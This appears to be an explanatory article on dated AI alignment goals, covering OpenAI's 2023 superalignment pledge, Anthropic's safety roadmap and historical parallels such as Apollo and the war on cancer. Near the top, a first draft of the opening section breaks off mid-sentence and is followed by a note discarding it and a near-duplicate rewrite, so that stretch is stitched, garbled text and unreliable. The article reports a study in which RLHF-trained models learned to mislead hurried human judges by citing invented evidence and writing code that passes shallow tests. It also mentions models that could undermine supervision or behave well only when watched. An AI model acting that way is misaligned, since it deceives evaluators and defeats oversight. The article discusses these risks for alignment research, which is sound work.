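# Dated goals in alignment research and OpenAI's superalignment pledge

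## What a dated alignment goal is

A dated alignment goal is a public commitment to achieve a particular result in AI alignment by a particular date. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend. The people doing the work choose the methods to reach the goal. The best-known dated goal is OpenAI's July 2023 pledge to solve the core technical challenges of aligning superintelligence within four years. OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic have set several more since then.

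### Why human judgement may not be enough

In 2023, OpenAI used "superintelligence" to mean AI well above human level. OpenAI explained in a footnote to *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the announcement of the pledge, that it chose this term over the more common AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly a system as capable as a person) because it wanted to aim for the harder target. In an interview with Daniel Filan, *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike, who co-led the team, described a system vastly smarter than people that might also run much faster and work alongside many copies of itself.

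Developers still do much of their alignment work with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has three steps. People rate a large number of a model's answers. Developers then train a second program, the reward model, to predict those ratings, since asking a person about every answer would cost too much. Finally they adjust the original model so that its answers score well with the reward model. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes a brake on the last step. Developers subtract a penalty from the score, so that training pushes up

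reward − β × KL,

where KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the model's outputs have drifted from what they were before this training, and β sets the price of drifting. The brake keeps the model away from gibberish that happens to score well. It is no help where the ratings themselves are wrong.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) distinguished between whether an answer is correct, whether a person in a hurry approves it, and what score the reward model gives it. Training optimizes the reward model's score, and developers hope that correctness will follow. The researchers trained small language models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, then gave people three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program. After RLHF, the judges approved more of the models' work, by 6 to 14 percentage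 points depending on the set-up, while correctness barely changed. The judges' error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7% on programs. In one of the question-answering set-ups it rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than chance for a yes-or-no judgement. The models had picked up habits such as citing invented evidence and writing code that was hard to read but passed the simple tests people tend to try.

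These were models of about seven billion parameters, tiny by current standards, and what the judges lacked was time. Other people with no time limit had supplied the correct answers. So the experiment is only an analogy for superintelligence, though to my mind-reading-free eye

That draft went wrong mid-sentence, so please discard it. The complete section follows.

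## What a dated alignment goal is

A dated alignment goal is a public commitment to reach a particular result in AI alignment by a particular date. The people doing the work choose the methods. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend. The best-known example is OpenAI's July 2023 pledge to solve the core technical challenges of aligning superintelligence within four years. OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic have set several more since then.

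### Why human judgement may not be enough

In 2023, OpenAI used "superintelligence" to mean AI well above human level. OpenAI explained in a footnote to *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the announcement of the pledge, that it chose this term over the more common AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly a system as capable as a person) because it wanted to aim at the harder target. In an interview with Daniel Filan, *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike, who co-led the team, described a system vastly smarter than people that might also run much faster and work alongside many copies of itself.

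Developers still do much of their alignment work with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has three steps. People rate a large number of a model's answers. Developers then train a second program, the reward model, to predict those ratings, since asking a person about every answer would cost too much. Finally they adjust the original model so that its answers score well with the reward model. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes a brake on the last step. Developers subtract a penalty from the score, so that training pushes up

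reward − β × KL,

where KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the model's outputs have drifted from what they were before this training, and β sets the price of drifting. The brake keeps the model away from gibberish that happens to score well. It is no help where the ratings themselves are wrong.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three measures of an answer: whether it is correct, whether a person in a hurry approves it, and what score the reward model gives it. Training optimizes the third, and developers hope that correctness will follow. The researchers trained small language models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, then gave human judges three minutes to assess each answer and ten to assess each program. After RLHF, the judges approved more of the models' work, by 6 to 14 percentage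 points depending on the set-up, but correctness barely changed. The judges' error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7% on programs. In one of the question-answering set-ups it rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than random guessing on a yes-or-no judgement. The models had learned, for example, to cite invented evidence and to write code that was hard to read but passed the simple tests people tend to try.

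These models had about seven billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The judges were short of time, and the correct answers came from other people who had no time limit. The experiment is therefore only an analogy for superintelligence, where even unlimited time might not be enough. But it does show that ordinary training can widen the gap between what is right and what looks right.

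*Deep Learning for Physicists* points out that human judges may also mark down a correct answer because they cannot follow it, and so train the model not to produce its better ideas. Leike raised the further problem that if AI systems do the work of millions of researchers, there will be too much for people to read, however clever they are.

The usual proposal is scalable oversight, which Leike defined as a portfolio of techniques that use AI to help people evaluate difficult work. One model might criticise another's answer, or two models might argue opposite sides before a human judge. Results are mixed. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) cites a case in which an AI critic did better than individual people, but people working with the critic did no better than the critic alone. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites tests of four oversight games in which debate did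 best, but success rates in all four fell as the overseen system grew stronger. Because oversight becomes less reliable as the danger grows, there is reason to want the research finished early, and a dated goal sets a deadline for it.

### The parts of a dated goal

A complete dated goal has five parts: the outcome, the date, the resources, the test of success, and the person or body accountable for it.

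Suppose a laboratory announces in January 2028 that by the end of 2030 it will have a tool for telling when a language model is lying. It assigns thirty staff and a tenth of its computers to the project. A university will prepare 400 conversations, half of them containing a lie, and the tool must catch at least 190 of the 200 lies with no more than ten false alarms. The laboratory's research director will publish the result, good or bad.

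The staff spend the first year looking for signs of lying in the model's internal activity, without success. In the second year they try having another model cross-examine the first, and in the third they combine the two methods. These changes don't alter the goal, because the announcement didn't specify a method. But if the laboratory halves the staff or decides that 150 lies will do, it has changed the goal, even if the press release keeps the same headline.

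In practice, goals tend to specify the outcome and the date more clearly than the rest. Even when a goal specifies resources, someone still has to provide them. OpenAI promised its team a fifth of the computing capacity it had secured by July 2023, but half a dozen sources later told Fortune (2024) that the team never received that allocation.

The test is harder to get right. OpenAI's definition of solving the problem included evidence and arguments that would convince the machine learning and safety community. That is a sensible standard for a scientific claim, but it leaves open who speaks for the community and how much dissent is too much. One goal in Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety targets, was easier to test. Anthropic wanted an automated system that could find more substantial weaknesses in its safeguards than outsiders found for prize money. In October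 2026 it reported that the system had matched or beaten the best human entry in all 24 comparisons. Anthropic assessed the result itself, but readers can at least see what would have counted as failure.

Leike told Filan that the team would have to tell the public if it missed its date. He also thought the team was badly placed to audit OpenAI because it was part of OpenAI. Telling the public is a real but weak obligation, since it gives no outsider the power to check the result or demand a remedy.

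### Forecasts, missions and conditional commitments

A forecast states what someone expects to happen, while a goal commits its owner to trying to make something happen, so the two can have quite different dates. In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave both a forecast and a goal for interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings to explain or predict its behaviour. He would bet strongly on interpretability becoming a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced AI within five to ten years, which means 2030 to 2035. Anthropic's goal, he wrote, was for interpretability to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. The goal may be a little more modest than the forecast, but he still seems, without contradicting himself, to have set a target earlier than he would have bet on.

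A dated goal is hard to judge when its wording shifts between a goal and a prediction. In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it was "plausible" that OpenAI would have an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* calls this a goal. By June 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"*, the company was describing an internal belief that by March 2028 AI systems "may" be doing a significant fraction of its research together with its staff. If March 2028 passes without such a system, it will be hard to tell from this wording whether OpenAI missed a goal or made a poor prediction.

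A mission has no date. OpenAI's November 2026 essay *People must remain in control of the future* opens with the belief that AI should maximise human empowerment and leave people in control. A company can work towards that for decades without reaching a date when anyone can establish that it has failed.

A conditional commitment takes effect when a specified event happens, rather than on a set date. In its roadmap, for example, Anthropic commits to extending its existing protections to more uses of its models if it determines that the models could significantly help moderately resourced, expert-backed teams make chemical or biological weapons of exceptional destructive potential. The advantage is that if the capability arrives early, the duty does too. But someone has to decide whether the condition has been met, which isn't necessary with a date, and in this case Anthropic decides.

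The two forms can also be combined. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, notes that Anthropic commits to pursue the relevant goals in its roadmap once its models reach a threshold for automating research. Most of those goals have their own dates.

### Two reasons for a date

The first reason is that if a dangerous system is coming, the safety work has to be ready before it arrives. Amodei described a race between interpretability and model intelligence, and thought AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might exist as soon as 2026 or 2027. OpenAI believed in 2023 that superintelligence could arrive within the decade.

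Nobody knows when a dangerous AI system will arrive, so a careful planner has to work from the early end of the range of possible dates. Suppose the planner sees a 10% chance of such a system before 2028 and a 50% chance before 2035. Alignment work that finishes at the start of 2035 would then have a 50% chance of being too late. Finishing at the start of 2028 would lower that chance to 10%, not counting the months other people need to put the results to use.

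The second reason is the effect on people. Anthropic hopes its public goals will act as a "forcing function" that makes departments with different managers coordinate and prioritize the same work. A date can also help with recruitment. OpenAI coupled its deadline with an appeal to machine learning researchers who had never worked on alignment, and Amodei asked neuroscientists and academics to work on interpretability. Neither appeal is good evidence that a date attracts recruits, because each came with other attractions, such as paid posts and an important problem.

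Anthropic's record suggests that the effect depends on circumstances. In May 2026 it declined to set a new date for improving its data retention, saying that other internal processes would keep the work moving. The same day, it moved the first deadline for some experimental security projects from May to September to free resources for a broader security effort, even though it had published the original date.

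Leike gave both reasons when Filan asked about the four-year timeline. The team wanted a target that was ambitious but felt achievable, and whose results would still be usable if AI advanced very fast. A date that meets all of these conditions may not exist.

When an alignment goal needs to be met depends on when the dangerous system will arrive. To motivate people, the date must be near enough to change what they do this month and far enough off for them to believe in it. By Amodei's figures, the goal needed to be met around 2026 or 2027, but his confident bet on the science was for 2030 or later. A 2027 goal fits the need, but a researcher who shares his forecast may privately doubt it. A 2032 goal would be easier to believe but might come five years too late. Conversely, if the danger were thirty years off, a distant deadline would meet the need but hurry nobody.

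The reasons for setting a date can also conflict after it is set. If the date is based on need, new evidence about the speed of AI progress should change it. Leike accepted that the team would have longer if progress were slower and would have to change its plan if progress were faster. But a deadline that moves with every new estimate soon stops putting pressure on anyone. An organisation that wants both benefits may have to keep the public date fixed while revising its private plans, or explain each change well enough that people still believe the next date.

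### The goals from 2023 to 2026

The table lists the main goals relevant to alignment as of the end of November 2026. Two concern AI research in general, and are included because OpenAI's 2023 plan was to build an automated alignment researcher, an AI system that does alignment research at roughly the level of a human researcher, and use it to work out how to align superintelligence. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) describes the "research intern" as a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, which is much less than the 2023 plan called for. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, by October 2026 its agents were completing an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The Constitution in the table is Anthropic's public statement of how its Claude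 models should behave.

| Goal | Set by | When | Due | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solve the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment | OpenAI | July 2023 | July 2027 | Date still ahead; OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024 |
| Interpretability that reliably detects most model problems | Anthropic, through Amodei | April 2025 | "By 2027" | Open |
| Automated research intern | OpenAI | October 2025 | September 2026 | OpenAI says it met the goal, as Engadget reported |
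| Automated AI researcher | OpenAI | October 2025 | March 2028 | Open; OpenAI used softer wording in June 2026 |
| Uphold Claude's Constitution through audits and other checks | Anthropic | Early 2026 | No current date | Anthropic retired the goal in October 2026 while it reconsiders its alignment goals |
| Central records of all critical AI development at Anthropic, with AI checking them for threats | Anthropic | Early 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Open |

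## The Moon landing, the war on cancer and the Human Brain Project as dated goals

Governments and scientists set dated goals long before anyone set one for alignment. In 1961 President Kennedy set the goal of landing a man on the Moon before the end of the decade. In 1970 Congress called for conquering cancer by 1976, the country's bicentennial. In 2009 the neuroscientist Henry Markram said he could simulate a human brain in a computer within ten years. Of the three, only the Moon landing happened on time. Its planners, unlike the others, already had the science they needed. The economist Richard Nelson thought this kind of difference explains much of why some such efforts succeed and others fail.

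### The Moon before 1970

Kennedy was looking for a race that the United States could win. On 12 April 1961 the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin became the first person to orbit the Earth, and two days later Kennedy asked his advisers, "Is there any place we can catch them?" *The Apollo Decision and Its Lessons for Policy-Makers* (Logsdon, 1970) reconstructs the next six weeks from memoranda and interviews. Kennedy asked Vice President Lyndon Johnson whether the country could get ahead with a laboratory in space, a flight round the Moon or a landing. The rocket engineer Wernher von Braun favoured a landing because it needed rockets with about ten times the performance of the Soviets' existing ones, so the Soviet lead would matter much less.

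Engineers had been working on a Moon landing for years. The Army already had a plan for a twelve-man lunar outpost by the end of 1966. NASA, the civilian space agency, had chosen a landing as its long-term aim in 1959, and in February 1961 one of its task forces concluded that a landing by 1967 was feasible. Von Braun estimated 1967 or 1968. Logsdon wrote that the project needed no "technological breakthroughs", only an extension of capabilities that engineers were already developing or studying. In April 1961 NASA had not yet launched a man into space and still had an enormous amount to build, but its engineers could say what they would need to build.

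On 25 May, Kennedy proposed to Congress the goal of landing a man on the Moon and returning him safely to Earth "before this decade is out", as quoted in NASA's *Excerpt from the ‘Special Message to the Congress on Urgent National Needs’*. This deadline was at least two years later than NASA's own estimate, and the programme used nearly all of the extra time.

The Moon landing was also expensive. President Eisenhower had refused to approve one after his science advisers estimated that it would cost $34 to $46 billion, and Kennedy's budget director warned of more than $40 billion. The programme ended up costing $25.4 billion, or $151 billion in 2010 dollars, according to Arms Control Wonk (2012). If these figures cover the same work, that was less than either estimate. Congress funded the programme and NASA ran it. Logsdon thought the method was essentially concentrated effort under concentrated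 control, and he worried about how well that fitted with democracy.

The result was easy to check. Neil Armstrong stepped onto the Moon on 20 July 1969, and the crew returned to Earth four days later, with five months of the decade left.

The goal did not lead to a permanent programme. The historian Gerard DeGroot notes that polls found a clear majority who thought Apollo worth the money only once in the 1960s. NSTA's *Moon Landings* records that President Nixon kept Apollo going until 1972. Kennedy had wanted to beat the Soviet Union, and by then the United States had done so.

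### A cure for cancer by 1976

A full-page advertisement in the New York Times on 9 December 1969, less than five months after the landing, told Nixon that he could cure cancer and asked, "Why don't we try to conquer cancer by America's 200th birthday?" Rettig (1977), in *Cancer Crusade*, traced the campaign to Mary Lasker, a philanthropist who had lobbied for medical research since the 1940s. She had been reading a book by the physician Solomon Garb, who drew several lessons from the space programme: money can buy scientific talent, a clear goal helps, and an agency should report directly to the president. The advertisement quoted the cancer specialist Sidney Farber, who believed a cure was close and only will, money and planning were lacking.

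Congress adopted the 1976 date with little thought. In March 1970 Senator Ralph Yarborough proposed a panel to recommend how to cure the major forms of cancer by 1976. That summer both houses unanimously passed a resolution calling the conquest of cancer "a national crusade to be accomplished by 1976". Rettig found nobody in Congress, the National Cancer Institute, the American Cancer Society or the wider scientific community who spoke out to call the goal preposterous.

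Yarborough's panel, half scientists and doctors and half lay people, reported in December 1970. It recommended raising the National Cancer Institute's budget from $230 million in fiscal 1971 to between $800 million and $1 billion by fiscal 1976. It also recommended creating a new cancer agency independent of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the institute's parent body. The agency's legal mission would be to conquer cancer "at the earliest possible time". Congress had named a target year, but the panel did not propose a binding deadline.

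No one defined success in the war on cancer. Doctors distinguish nearly a hundred types of cancer. "Conquest" could mean a cure for each of them, cures for the most common ones, or a large fall in deaths.

Many medical scientists thought the plan was premature. They believed that the main obstacle to preventing and treating cancer was ignorance of the underlying biology, and that researchers would make the necessary discoveries only if they were free to choose their own problems. A medical committee advising the government had made a similar argument in 1945, writing that "discovery cannot be achieved by directive" and that advances against cancer might well come from unrelated fields. On this view, money could speed up research but could not guarantee a cure by a particular year.

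Lasker's allies replied that the disease killed too many people for the country to wait until the basic science was complete, and that doctors should try whatever might work now. Drugs had raised the median survival of children with acute leukaemia from four months to three years in many clinics. In 1930 fewer than one cancer patient in five lived five years after treatment, and by the late 1950s one in three did. These gains were a good reason to pay for more trials of treatments, but they gave little reason to expect a cure in five years, since the rise in five-year survival had taken nearly thirty.

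Rettig thought that the scientists argued their case badly. They offered anecdotes about past discoveries and never seriously challenged the panel's claim that cancer research faced unusually good opportunities. Their position was also awkward, because saying that money won't buy a cure invites the question of what medical research money does buy. They had more success on organisation, since the National Cancer Act, which Nixon signed on 23 December 1971, kept the National Cancer Institute inside NIH. But the act also raised the rank of the institute's director and let him bypass the officials above him by sending his budget to the White House budget office.

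The panel's chairman, the investor Benno Schmidt, later described the state of knowledge much as the critics had. Memorial Sloan Kettering's *Mission Possible* quotes him as saying in 1995, of cancer and other diseases, that "we didn't know what any of those things were", and that basic research had to come before any hope of a cure. He was speaking more than twenty years later and may have remembered his own views too favorably, but his panel's plan had asked for ample fundamental research. So although the public heard a promise of a cure, part of the money was always going to fund research into what cancer was.

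In 1975 the National Cancer Institute's director, Frank Rauscher, issued a report called *Cancer Program is Well Underway*. The Cancer Letter's *A document in perspective* (2021) notes that the programme's most optimistic supporters had promised a cure by the following year, the US bicentennial, but no cure was found by then. Within a decade of the National Cancer Act, critics were calling it a failure, according to Fred Hutch's *Nixon's War on Cancer* (2016), and 45 years after the Act cancer was still the second leading cause of death in the United States.

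The campaign did produce a great deal else. By 1977, Rettig wrote, the federal government was financing cancer research on a scale "fully four times as great" as before the Act. Emanuel (2021) reported in *50 years ago this week President Nixon signed the National Cancer Act* that the Act also set up training programmes. Fred Appelbaum, deputy director of the Fred Hutchinson cancer centre in Seattle, said that the centre would not exist without the Act. In a statement on the Cancer History Project's website, Rauscher credited the Act with helping the institute expand its research on viruses and cancer. He thought that the identification of oncogenes, genes that can help turn a cell cancerous, might be one of the most important legacies of that research.

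Appelbaum and Rauscher both ran organisations that the Act paid for, so they are not neutral judges. The virus programme had begun in the mid-1960s, so the Act enlarged it but did not start it. And nobody knows what other biologists would have found with the same money. But Memorial Sloan Kettering's account, too, credits the Act with breakthroughs in fundamental biology that are now helping against many cancers. If that is right, the money eventually paid for the knowledge that the critics had said was missing.

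President Obama revived the goal in January 2016, when he called for America to cure cancer "once and for all", but he named no year. Aberlin's *Shooting for the Moon* sets his words beside Nixon's.

### A human brain in a computer by 2019

Markram made his promise on 22 July 2009, at the TEDGlobal conference in Oxford. *The Human Brain Project Hasn’t Lived Up to Its Promise* (2019), an Atlantic article published on the tenth anniversary, quotes him as saying, "We can do it within 10 years." His existing project had modelled a column of about 10,000 neurons from a rat's brain. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, more than eight million times as many.

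Markram did not specify what his simulation would have to do to count as a success. A computer might run equations for 86 billion neurons without doing anything a brain does. Markram hoped the simulation would help people understand perception and perhaps even physical reality. The closest he came to a test was a joke that, if the team succeeded, they would send a hologram to give a talk at TED.

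The European Commission still gave his Human Brain Project one of two grants of about a billion euros in January 2013, after a two-year contest, according to National Geographic's *Will We Ever… Simulate the Brain?*, which described many neuroscientists as already in an uproar over the idea.

The Commission was to provide about €50 million a year for a core project that the consortium's leaders controlled. Another €50 million a year was to come from "partnering projects", which national funding bodies would largely pay for. About half the headline sum therefore depended on researchers outside the core choosing to take part.

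In June 2014 the project's leaders submitted a plan for the next phase that cut a neuroscience subproject and its 18 laboratories. On 7 July neuroscientists published the *Open message to the European Commission concerning the Human Brain Project* (2014). They called the aim of understanding the brain noble, but said that the project was too narrow, badly governed and not on course. They asked for a transparent review and, if it could not fix these problems, for the money to go to neuroscience more broadly, preferably as grants to individual researchers. If the Commission refused, they would not apply for partnering projects and would urge colleagues not to either.

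That last threat put at risk the half of the budget that the project's leaders did not control. Science|Business' *Brainstorm* (2014) reported that more than 500 scientists had signed within three days, and that they thought the field needed more basic research before it could usefully simulate a brain. By September more than 750 had signed, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *European brain initiative mired in too much IT* (2014). In Scientific American's *Neuroscientists Threaten to Boycott the Human Brain Project*, Zach Mainen, one of the signatories, described the project as a narrow computing effort without a realistic plan for understanding the brain. The signatories had an interest of their own, since many of them could have competed for the grants they proposed, but their scientific complaint matched the doubts that people had raised when the project won its money.

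The letter changed who ran the project and what it did. A mediation followed, and in March 2015 the mediators largely agreed with the critics about governance. The project's board dissolved the three-man executive committee on which Markram sat, and cognitive neuroscience returned to the core programme. The leaders put less weight on a single simulated brain and more on databases, brain atlases and software for other laboratories. The Commission did not move the money elsewhere, which the signatories had requested as a last resort.

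By July 2019, no one had simulated a human brain. The Human Brain Project continued until 2023 and left behind EBRAINS, a shared collection of data and computing tools for neuroscience. EBRAINS is useful, but it falls far short of what Markram had promised at Oxford.

### Nelson's argument

In 1965, after riots in the Watts district of Los Angeles, an official commission quoted by DeGroot asked what good it would do the nation to put a man on the Moon if it could not cure the sickness in its cities. Nelson's 1977 book *The Moon and the Ghetto* is about a version of the same question, why a country that can land people on the Moon can't teach poor children to read or make its slums decent places to live.

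A popular explanation in 1969 was too little effort. Logsdon quotes a New York Times columnist who thought the same concentration of effort and control might bring similar success in "some useful earthly project". Nelson did not deny that effort and politics matter, but he argued that a concentrated effort applies existing know-how on a large scale. When nobody knows what would work, a larger budget and a firmer chain of command may only produce more of what people were already doing.

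Nelson used "know-how" to mean more than scientific theory. *The Uneven Evolution of Human Know-how*, a set of slides on the subject, defines it as the body of knowledge that shapes and supports what skilled people in a field do. Know-how has grown very unevenly. The slides contrast infectious diseases, where progress has been great, with many cancers, where it has not. In *The Moon and the Ghetto revisited*, Nelson (2011) similarly contrasted the cure of once-deadly diseases with the education of children, which has improved little. According to the slides, progress is uneven broadly because societies put more and better resources into some fields and because progress is harder in others.

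When planners know the science behind a goal, they can set a deadline by dividing the goal into pieces of work, estimating how long each will take and adding some margin. NASA did roughly this for the Moon landing. If the science is unknown, the schedule has to include discoveries, which nobody can estimate in the same way. The 1976 target for curing cancer was chosen to match the US bicentennial, and Markram's ten-year target for simulating a human brain had no comparable engineering estimates behind it.

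Nelson's explanation would be circular if the only evidence that know-how existed were a project's success. For these three projects, there is evidence from before the outcome. NASA's task force reported eight years before the landing, medical scientists objected to the cancer plan five years before 1976, and neuroscientists doubted Markram's plan at least six years before his date. But experts did not all agree. Farber, a distinguished specialist, said that a cure for cancer was near. A senator deciding whom to believe in 1970 would have done better to ask each side to list the remaining steps than to rely on their credentials.

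Of the three cases, the cancer campaign comes closest to separating the effect of money from that of knowledge. Over a few years, the annual budget quadrupled from about $200 million to about $800 million, the lower end of what the panel had requested, but there was still no cure. This suggests that money wasn't all that was missing. The increase may still have been useful, since research can take decades to produce results.

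The Human Brain Project is a weaker test because its failure could have had several causes. Its critics said that the science was missing, but they also complained about its management, and half its budget was uncertain.

Logsdon's paper lists four conditions for another decision like Kennedy's, one about knowledge and three about politics. Experts must know with high probability that the objective is technically feasible. The issue must have been through enough political debate to show who supports and opposes it. A dramatic event must create an opening, and leaders must have the skill and the inclination to use it. By 1971 the cancer campaign had strong political support, very capable organisers and, in the Moon landing, a model that everyone understood, but it had little evidence that its goal was technically feasible.

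Yet Logsdon himself, writing a month after the advertisement, included "aspects of health" among the problems that an effort like Apollo might solve. He may have been right about some of them, because parts of cancer medicine needed no new science. Doctors could already detect early cancer of the uterus with the Pap test, and could treat it successfully more than 90 percent of the time if it had not spread widely. They also knew that smoking was the main cause of lung cancer. Congress could have set a date for screening most women without waiting for a new discovery. But it would have had to persuade millions of them to take a test they were avoiding, and Logsdon thought that the Apollo approach would fail where success required changing deep-seated behaviour.

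These three cases cannot show how much of the difference was due to know-how. All three are famous because of how they ended. A fair sample would include dated goals that failed with little notice, and any that succeeded although the science was missing at the start. Apollo also differed from the other two in too many ways: it had far more money, a single agency in charge, a rival to beat and a result that anyone could see on television. The 1945 medical committee could also point to a success for directed research within medicine, the wartime development of drugs against malaria.

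## OpenAI's July 2023 pledge to solve superintelligence alignment in four years

OpenAI published most of its plan for aligning superintelligence almost a year before it set a deadline. *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), by Jan Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu, gives no date but has the same central idea as the 2023 pledge, which is to build an AI system that can do alignment research and then let it work on the problems that people can't solve.

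### The plan before the deadline

The 2022 plan had three parts: training AI with human feedback, training AI to help people evaluate other AI, and training AI to do alignment research. OpenAI had already used human feedback to make InstructGPT, a family of models that follow instructions. People preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of an ordinary language model a hundred times larger. The extra training took less than 2% of the compute used to train GPT-3, plus about 20,000 hours of human feedback.

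Leike and his colleagues did not expect human feedback to be enough to align AGI, and hoped to extend it by having AI help people judge a model's output. In one test, people found 50% more flaws in summaries on average when they had critical comments written by a model.

They knew of no alignment method that would keep working however capable AI became, and thought finding one was probably very hard. So they set a more modest goal, to build a system that did alignment research faster and better than people and could take over the search. Leike called such a system an "alignment MVP", according to Towards Data Science's *AI Alignment at OpenAI*. MVP stands for minimum viable product, a start-up term for the simplest version of a product that is good enough to use.

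The three researchers admitted that OpenAI was investing too little in interpretability and in robustness, which means making a model behave well even when someone tries to make it fail. They also admitted that the least capable AI that could help with alignment might already be too dangerous to use unless it had been aligned. The 2023 plan devoted a step to robustness and interpretability, but the team would still have to align its AI helper before relying on it.

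In a New Yorker article quoted at length in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16* (2026), Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported that during several meetings in the spring of 2023, Altman stopped talking about endowing a prize for outsiders who solved the problem and began to argue for an in-house team. Anyone who offers a prize has to say what counts as winning and usually has to find judges, but a company can set up a team without doing either. A team inside OpenAI could also do things that outsiders couldn't. Leike told Filan that he could work closely with the people building the next model and find out whether his team's methods helped to align it.

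OpenAI's alignment team had been split between people who aligned current models, such as GPT-4, and people who studied problems that only future models would have. After ChatGPT became a success, the work on current models spread across the company and involved more than a hundred people, while the work on future models became Superalignment.

### The announcement of 5 July 2023

Leike and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, signed the announcement and were to lead the team together. The announcement covers all five parts of a dated goal (outcome, date, resources, test and accountability), but gives little detail on some of them.

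In the opening lines of the pledge, OpenAI committed to solving the problem of steering and controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Further down, in large letters, it set a narrower goal, to "solve the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment in four years".

The pledge was limited to "technical" problems. Leike told Filan that the team wanted to work out how to align one AI system with one set of human values. Which values those should be and how society should choose them were separate questions, as were misuse and the possibility that AI would faithfully serve corporations whose interests were bad for people. OpenAI wrote in the announcement that managing the risks would also require new institutions for governance.

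The word "core" presumably excludes some challenges too, but OpenAI did not list the core ones. When Filan asked what they were, Leike gave a broad description: the general technical measures for aligning a superintelligence with a set of human values. If OpenAI claims success in July 2027 and some problems remain, people could reasonably disagree about whether those are core.

The team's subject confused some readers. The newsletter *AISN 14* explained that "superalignment" meant aligning superintelligent systems rather than doing alignment extremely well. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating 'Superintelligent' AI* mistakenly reported that the team's work would revolve around the safety of current models, along with misuse, bias and disinformation, all of which OpenAI had said were the job of other people at the company.

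The date was clearer, since four years from the announcement is July 2027 and Leike said "mid-2027". If superintelligence arrived within the decade, as OpenAI thought it could, a team that finished on time might have no time to spare, or it might have two or three years.

OpenAI promised the project a fifth of the compute it had secured by then and the time of two senior people. Leike said the secured compute included hardware on order. OpenAI did not specify a budget or the number of staff.

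OpenAI stated its test of success in a footnote: convincing the machine learning and safety community. Another footnote said that OpenAI chose to focus on superintelligence rather than AGI partly because it was uncertain how fast the technology would progress. That choice made the test harder to pass. Nobody had a superintelligence to experiment on in 2023, and the team might not have one in 2027 either, so its evidence would have to come from weaker systems, together with an argument that the results would carry over to superintelligence.

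Leike told Filan that he worried less about clearly misaligned systems, which he thought companies would not release, than about systems that were probably fine. He imagined a company holding back a model that could earn a billion dollars a week because a few experts were still worried. After weeks of further tests, the experts still could not say whether it was aligned. His remedy was to get much better at measuring alignment.

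### From an automated researcher to superintelligence

Leike told Rob Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast in August 2023 that perhaps nobody alive today could solve the problem of aligning a system vastly smarter than people. But he thought it was much easier to align the next generation of models, which would be only somewhat more capable than the current one.

The plan builds on that easier problem. If people can align a model that is about as good at alignment research as they are, that model should be able to align a slightly more capable successor. The successor would then align the model after it, and so on up to superintelligence. At each step, the researchers must be confident enough in the new model to trust its work on the next one, because later models could inherit a mistake.

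Filan asked whether the four-year goal was only to build the automated researcher. Leike said the four years also had to cover using it to solve superintelligence alignment.

He expected AI to take over the team's work one kind of task at a time. Some tasks were ordinary machine learning, such as writing and running experiment code, and others were specific to alignment, such as choosing the experiment that would be most informative about scalable oversight. He expected the wider industry to automate the ordinary tasks anyway, so his team would concentrate on the alignment tasks. The tasks could be small. An AI system that reads a paper and suggests good follow-up experiments is useful even if it has no long-term goals.

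Leike wanted to automate 99% or 99.9% of the tasks, because the last few percent make a large difference. If all tasks take equally long and people still do a fraction h of them, the same staff can do 1/h times as much work. That is 100 times as much at 99% automation and 1,000 times as much at 99.9%.

This assumes that people accept the AI's work without checking it. If checking a task takes a fraction c of the time needed to do it, the gain is

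1 / (h + c(1 − h)).

With h at 1% and c at 10%, the gain falls from a hundredfold to about ninefold. Further automation barely helps, since the gain is only tenfold even with h at zero. To get the gains Leike hoped for, the team would need either very fast checking or good reasons to trust work that nobody had checked in detail.

This is why he described the team's job as making an automated researcher trustworthy. He assumed others would make it clever enough. His team had tried GPT-4 on alignment research and found it not very useful. The four-year schedule therefore depended on a model that did not yet exist and the team was not responsible for building.

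### Training, validation and stress tests

OpenAI divided the work on the automated researcher into developing a scalable training method, validating the resulting model, and stress-testing the whole process. Besides the limits of human judgement, a footnote to its announcement listed two other ways existing methods could fail. A model that behaves well in training may not behave well in use, and a future model might be able to detect and undermine its supervision.

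Leike told Wiblin that researchers had to keep their training methods separate from their validation methods. If they train a model on the same test they use to check it, the model may learn only to pass the test. They then can't tell whether the model is trying to help or only behaves well when people are looking.

Scalable oversight was the main source of training feedback. Leike's standard example was finding bugs in a program. People struggle to find every bug in a long program, but they can much more easily confirm one that an AI critic has pointed out. Criticizing a program is also simpler than writing it, so people can train the critic first and then use it to help supervise the AI that writes the program. That help lets them train a better assistant for harder work.

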